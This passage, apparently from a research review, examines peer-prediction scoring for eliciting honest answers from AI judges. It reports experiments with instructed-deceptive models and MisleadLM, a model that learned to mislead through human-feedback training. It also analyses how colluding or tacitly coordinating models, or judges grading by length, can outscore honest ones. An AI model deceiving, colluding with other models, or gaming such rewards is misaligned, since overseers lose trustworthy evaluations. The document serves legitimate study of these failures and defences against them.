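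Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with honest and deceptive versions of three different models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The inverse scaling remained, which counts against similarity between copies as the explanation and against the idea that the method works only when honest participants outnumber the others. But the deceptive versions all followed the same kind of prompt, so their answers could have shared a tone that the expert detected.

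A further test used MisleadLM, a version of Llama-2-7B that learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. Its deception is the most realistic in the study because nobody told the model to lie. Weak experts again did better than strong ones. However, MisleadLM's training had rewarded it for convincing human raters and had never rewarded it for fooling a peer-prediction score.

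All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The headline figure of 405 billion parameters applies only to the test that ranked models by size, but the largest model that Qiu and colleagues asked to deceive had 27 billion.

### When liars are no longer a minority

The theorems consider only one participant lying at a time. To see what happens when several lie, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and varied how many were deceptive. Given how the score is calculated, the outcome should depend on three averages: the information shared by two honest answers (h), by two deceptive answers (d), and by one of each (x).

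| Liars among four | Honest participant's score | Liar's score | Honesty scores higher if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 2h + x | 3x | h > x |
| Two | h + 2x | d + 2x | h > d |
| Three | 3x | 2d + x | x > d |

A single liar loses as long as the honest answers resemble one another more than they resemble the lie. With two liars, the result depends on whether the honest answers resemble each other more than the lies do. They probably will if participants make up their lies independently, since a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. But copies of the same model with the same prompt may well choose the same convincing lie. With three liars, an honest participant wins only if the lies resemble one another less than they resemble the honest answer.

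With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest participants scored higher when there was one liar, but liars scored higher when there were two or three. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, honest participants still scored higher when there were two liars, and the results were mixed with three.

The researchers also asked what a single participant would gain by changing its behaviour while the others kept their answers, which is closer to what the theorems cover. With SmolLM-360M, honesty was generally the better choice, however many of the others lied. This comparison matters most to a developer using the score as a training reward, whereas a developer ranking finished models needs honest participants to score higher than the dishonest ones in the same group.

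None of these liars had coordinated. Participants that agreed in advance on a false answer, or on a phrase to include in every answer, could raise d as much as they liked. In the slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, both to counter such collusion and to address the problem that a participant gains nothing by reporting something only it knows. They concede that these remedies are "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

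### Related training methods

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar signal to improve models that have not been told to lie. Several small models worked on the same problems, and their responses were combined into one. The pointwise mutual information between each response and the combined one determined how strongly the model learned from that example. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The gap between how well the models checked answers and how well they produced them shrank by 26% to 40%. Because the combined response serves as the answer key, the method depends on it being right more often than the individual responses.

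*Internal Coherence Maximization*, a method on Anthropic's alignment research site, needs only one model. It searches for a logically consistent set of labels that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. The idea is that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, and training only has to draw them out. Qiu and colleagues suggest exploring the connection with peer prediction in future work. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) aims to make models less inclined to tell users what they want to hear, using a training reward based on the older Bayesian Truth Serum.

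*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) removes the other participants. The model reports on a task, and the mechanism then collects more reports on the same task and on newly drawn ones, counting the attempts in each case until a report matches the original. If a report recurs in half of the attempts on the same task but only a tenth of those on other tasks, the first match takes an average of 2 attempts on the same task and 10 on the others. This difference shows that the report carries information about that task. The counts give unbiased estimates of Shannon information without a second model, an answer key or an expert's probabilities. However, a critic still has to decide when two reports match, and a model that makes the same mistake every time it sees a task would match itself perfectly.

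## When do the honesty guarantees fail?

The guarantees for peer prediction assume that a judge learns only how good an answer seems. In practice, a judge also sees the answer's length, tone and use of bullet points, and judges can agree on these features without assessing quality.

Suppose half of the answers are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Two judges who assess quality call half the answers "good" and agree 80% of the time. If they instead call every long answer "good" and every short one "bad", they always agree. The table shows each judge's average earnings under five of the payments described earlier.

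| Payment | Both judge quality | Both report length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain agreement | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Original peer prediction, quadratic rule | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Kong's determinant payment, eight answers | 3.24 | 9.00 |

Every payment is higher when the judges report length instead of quality. Reporting length is also an equilibrium in each case, because a judge that switches back to reporting quality while its peer reports length matches the peer only by chance. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because length is extra information.

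Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that a mechanism cannot guarantee that judges will report the useful signal instead of an easier one if it calculates rewards from their reports alone and doesn't require the designer to know how likely each report is. When judges could honestly report either of two kinds of signal under such a mechanism, both earn the same or one earns more, and the reports don't reveal which kind the designer wanted. There is therefore always a possible setting in which the easier signal earns at least as much as the useful one. If forming a real judgment takes effort, every judge in that setting is better off reporting the easier signal.

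The theorem doesn't show that such settings are common. Where judges agree more closely about quality than about any easily assessed feature, honesty can still be the equilibrium with the highest reward. A single judge also has no reason to switch to length while the others stay honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward rule, a judge in the example scores higher by relying on quality as long as length decides less than 37.5% of its peer's verdicts and quality decides the rest. Above that share, it scores higher by relying on length. Training on this reward would therefore tend to correct a mild length bias and worsen a severe one.

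### How often does someone have to check?

A designer who can get trusted verdicts on some of the answers could pay judges by those verdicts on those answers and by peer prediction on the rest. Gao and colleagues find that a simpler scheme, which pays a fixed amount for every unchecked answer, needs no more checks than this combined scheme and usually gives a stronger guarantee.

In the length example, suppose a careful judge agrees with the trusted evaluator 80% of the time, and a judge that reports length agrees 50% of the time. The designer scores each checked answer by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the trusted evaluator in place of the peer. Careful reading then earns 0.30 points per check on average, and reporting length earns nothing. Suppose also that the effort of careful reading is equivalent to losing 0.05 points per answer.

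If judges get a fixed reward for unchecked answers, careful reading is worthwhile when 0.30 × p is more than 0.05, where p is the share of answers checked, so the designer has to check about 17% of them. No judge's reward depends on another judge's report, so honesty is the best choice whatever the others do, and judges gain nothing by coordinating on length.

If Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment replaces the fixed amount, honest judges earn 0.30 on every answer, checked or not, which leaves 0.25 after effort. Judges who all report length earn 0.50 on each unchecked answer and nothing on checked ones. The honest equilibrium pays more only when 0.50 × (1 − p) falls below 0.25, so the designer has to check half the answers, three times as many as before. Multiplying all the payments by ten cuts the share that must be checked to under 2% with fixed pay, but only to 41% with peer prediction, because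 the reward for agreeing on length grows too.

Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed if, with no checks and ignoring effort, the low-effort equilibrium pays more than honesty. They show that all the mechanisms of this kind that they knew of meet this condition when all agents see the same low-effort signal and its values are equally common. Kong's determinant payment, which came later, also meets the condition in the length example.

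The trusted evaluator's verdicts also must not track answer length. If they match length on 60% of answers instead of 50%, reporting length earns 0.10 per check, and the designer must check 25% of answers instead of 17%. At a 75% match, the designer would have to check every answer.

A more basic objection is that trusted verdicts may not exist for the work of a model stronger than any available evaluator. The designer could mix in questions with known answers, but this works only if the judges can't tell which ones they are. Another option is a hierarchy that de Alfaro and others proposed in 2015 for students who grade one another. Teachers check the top layer of graders, and peer prediction provides the incentives in the layers below. Honesty is the only equilibrium if the top layer has a strong enough incentive and every student knows which layer they are in.

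### Scoring only the agreement a model can't explain

A designer who knows what the low-effort signal is can remove its effect from the score while leaving it in the reports. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to detect crowd workers who copy their labels from a language model. Ordinary peer prediction can reward these workers well because two workers who copy from the same model often agree.

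The organiser has a language model label the questions too, groups them by that label, and applies the correlated agreement mechanism within each group. A worker's bonus and penalty then come from questions that the model labelled the same way. Grouping answers by length solves the length example in the same way. Two judges who report length say "good" for every long answer, so their bonus and penalty cancel within that group. Judges who assess quality still earn 0.30.

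Copying is harder to cancel out, because a model's labels vary between runs. Suppose two workers' copied labels and the organiser's own set each match the model's usual label on 90% of questions, that they deviate from it independently, and that the labels are balanced. Without grouping, the copyists earn 0.32 points, slightly more than the 0.30 earned by two honest workers who agree 80% of the time. With grouping, the copyists earn about 0.12, while the honest workers still earn 0.30 if their opinions are unrelated to the model's.

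Zhang and colleagues tested this with two sets of human labels and five models, including GPT-4 and Mistral-7B. One set had 3,459 social media comments that workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other had 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot answers. Conditioning on a model's labels did not remove all the correlation among copied labels. But when the organiser used the same model as the copyists, the remaining correlation was generally weaker than the correlation between two people. In the chatbot comparisons, GPT-4's labels were more informative about a person's label than one expert's were about another's, until the researchers conditioned on a separate set of GPT-4 labels.

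This is enough to penalise workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. It doesn't cover workers who form their own opinion and then blend it with the model's, for example by marking a comment toxic if either they or the model labelled it toxic. Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever some correlation between copied labels remains, there is at least one possible case in which a worker earns more by blending than by answering honestly.

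The detection test replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied from GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a real worker scored above a cheater, where 50% is chance. The figures in brackets are the 10th percentile over mixtures of cheaters.

| Task | Ordinary correlated agreement | Conditioned on GPT-4's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
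| Hateful | 84% (75%) | 85% (81%) |
| Offensive | 92% (88%) | 94% (91%) |
| Toxic | 89% (83%) | 91% (87%) |
| Chatbot comparisons | 70% (43%) | 85% (77%) |

Conditioning made a large difference only on the chatbot comparisons. Elsewhere, it helped mainly in the unfavourable mixtures. Labelling half the questions with the model was usually enough to beat the ordinary method. If the organiser doesn't know which model the cheaters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest.

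In a panel of models, conditioning on another model's verdict would often remove the information the designer wants. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, two of them score 0.32 for their shared information, but only 0.12 after conditioning on the third. The copyists get the same figures because the calculation is the same whether the common source is a chatbot's usual label or the truth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reward the wrong correlations if models become much better than people at the task.

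Conditioning does transfer when the designer uses something known to be irrelevant or too easy, such as an answer's length or format. The version of GEM that includes a paper's abstract already does this. A designer could also condition on the verdict of a model that sees only the first sentence of each answer, which would remove agreement based on first impressions.

### Mistakes that judges share

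Kong's method for ranking judges assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true quality of an answer is fixed, one judge's mistake doesn't help predict another's. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of balanced yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's scoring rule gives each 0.18 points. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they are both right on 72% and both wrong on 12%, and each gets 0.34 points, although neither is more accurate than before.

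If one of the two then learned to answer every question correctly, it would agree with its peer 80% of the time and its payment would fall to 0.30. The honesty guarantee still holds when judges share mistakes, because each judge still does best by reporting what it believes. But the payment no longer tracks accuracy. This matters once a developer trains on the payment, because training can change what a judge believes.

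In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested conditional independence. Nine judges from seven model families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then simulated judges that had the same error patterns at each level of difficulty but made their mistakes independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number with independent mistakes was less than one.

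The difficulty of the sentences explained only 7% of the gap. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, so this figure doesn't account for sentences that are hard only for models. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation.

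#### Choosing judges that differ

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared judges on pairs of answers with a known preferred answer. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on the RewardBench benchmark. In a wider group of six frontier judges, the correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. It was 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one.

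| Panel | Equivalent independent judges (RewardBench) | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| All six frontier judges | 1.88 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| Five open-weight judges | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Adding the weaker judges doubled the independent information but changed accuracy only slightly. Compared with the three-judge frontier panel, the panel of eleven got about seven fewer of the 400 RewardBench pairs right and ten more of the 300 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

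Wrong reference answers in the benchmark could account for some of the correlation among frontier judges. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on 5% of pairs, the measured correlation would still be about 0.33, because accurate judges would all disagree with the same wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but those judges make many more mistakes, which hide the effect.

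Shared training data is a plausible cause of shared mistakes, though the evidence is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists it, along with similar fine-tuning and architecture, among the possible explanations for correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations are partly a result of how the paper defines error, as the forecast minus the outcome, because the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models by reinforcement learning, the models' errors became slightly less correlated.

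A designer can't always tell from public information which models will make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links shared errors to having the same developer, the same architecture and similar size. But it describes two models with no publicly stated relationship that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. It is safer to choose judges by measuring how much their errors overlap on questions with known answers, for instance with CAPA.

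Pairing dissimilar judges can restore the reward for accuracy. If the judge in the earlier example had a peer that was right only 66% of the time but made independent mistakes, improving the judge's accuracy from 80% to 100% would raise its payment from about 0.10 to 0.16, though these payments are smaller than before. Pairing dissimilar judges doesn't help when every available model makes the same mistake.

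### Coordination without communication

Most of the guarantees also assume that judges can't agree on a strategy in advance, but language models may be able to coordinate without doing so. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), 16 language models and 301 people answered 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others would earn a reward only for matching another participant's answer, or only for giving a different one. The participants couldn't communicate. The table shows how often two answers matched.

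| Pair | No reward for matching | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Models gave matching answers far more often than people did, even without an incentive. With a reward for matching, they also moved towards obvious choices. When asked for a positive number, they answered "1" 5.8% of the time without the reward and 78.8% of the time with it.

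A judge under plain agreement has only two verdicts to choose from, so coordinating on "good" should be much easier than coordinating on a city. Payments based on several questions are harder to exploit, since a constant verdict earns nothing. To exploit them, both judges must pick the same rule, and its verdicts must vary from answer to answer. Kong's random ordering of the questions blocks rules based on position but not rules based on length, because reordering doesn't change an answer's length.

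In the length example, suppose each judge picks one of several unrelated rules, each of which splits the answers evenly. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, two judges with the same rule earn 0.50, and two with different rules earn nothing on average. Coordinating therefore pays more than honesty if the judges pick the same rule more than 60% of the time. In the experiment, copies of one model matched more often than this and different models matched less often, but nobody knows whether the rates for cities and colours also hold for judging rules. A designer can at least avoid pairing a model with a copy of itself, which also reduces shared mistakes.

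In the Halloween experiment, people found the uninformative equilibrium that paid well only after seeing one another's earlier claims. The matching rates suggest that models might find such an equilibrium on the first try, especially if the prompt states that agreement pays.

### Judges with different beliefs

Judges may also lack a common prior. Qiu and colleagues' second theorem allows for this, but it needs thousands of participants even for a multiple-choice question.

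*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that peer scoring can work with just two participants if the designer knows what each one would believe. A participant reports its type, which includes its private information. The designer looks up what a participant of that type believes about the others, and the quadratic rule scores that belief against what the others report. If a participant lies, the designer scores the wrong belief, which lowers the participant's expected payment as long as different types have different beliefs.

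In their example, a participant of type H thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other is also H, and one of type L is certain that the other is H. Under their version of the quadratic rule, an H expects a reward of 5/9 for honesty and 1/3 for claiming to be L. An L expects 1 for honesty and 7/9 for claiming to be H. Lying therefore lowers the expected reward by 2/9 in both cases. Rewards in training aren't money, so the designer can multiply them until this loss exceeds whatever the participant could gain by lying.

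Those beliefs come from a common prior, but the method doesn't require one. The earlier judge, who knew that only 2% of answers were flawed, had a reason to hide a flaw because the designer used forecasts of 43% and 12%. A designer who knew the judge's beliefs would use 20% and 10% instead, and the judge would again do better by being honest. But lying would lose the judge only about 0.009 points, compared with 0.098 when the judge and designer both believed that 10% of answers were flawed, so the payments would have to be about eleven times as large to give the same incentive.

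The requirement to know a model's beliefs is hard to meet. A developer could ask the model to forecast its peers' verdicts on past questions and score the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, but the forecasts might change with the topic or the wording of the prompt. Qiu and colleagues avoid this requirement by having an expert model supply the probabilities, but the expert's beliefs may not match the participants'. Bergemann and colleagues treat their mechanism as a benchmark and do not rule out other equilibria.

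### Does a model respond to the payment?

The guarantees don't cover a model that has not trained on a payment and doesn't know about it, though its score may still be a useful measurement. Such a model has no reason to coordinate with other models on length, but it may favour long answers for other reasons.

Describing the payment in the prompt can have a large effect, at least when the payment is simple. The cleanest evidence comes from the two rewarded conditions in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, whose prompts differed only in whether matching or differing earned the reward. Fifteen of the 16 models matched copies of themselves more often when matching was rewarded. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 85% of the time when matching was rewarded and 12% when differing was, while GPT-4o's rates were 74% and 39%. Gemma 3 27B's rate barely changed, at 92% and 93%. None of the models received anything,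 so the description alone changed most models' answers.

(The comparison with the unrewarded condition is less clean. The two rewarded prompts also told the model to think thoroughly, and three models matched less often when matching paid than when they had no incentive.)

Choosing the same city as another model is easier than responding to a peer-prediction payment. A model has no particular reason to prefer one city, but a judge already has an opinion of the answer and perhaps a view about what should happen to its author. The reward for matching is also easy to understand, whereas it takes a proof to establish the best response to a determinant payment. The designer could tell the model that honesty maximises its expected reward, and a model that accepts this doesn't need to work out the payment. But the payment adds nothing if the model would have been honest just because it was asked.

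A researcher could test whether a judge responds to rewards by having it grade the same answers under two prompts, one offering a reward for agreeing with a peer from another developer and the other for disagreeing. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge isn't responding to the reward. If they reverse, the researcher could replace the simple reward with Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism or Kong's and see whether accuracy rises, falls or stays the same. Using answers of known quality, with length varied independently, would show whether the judge had become more careful or had started grading by length.
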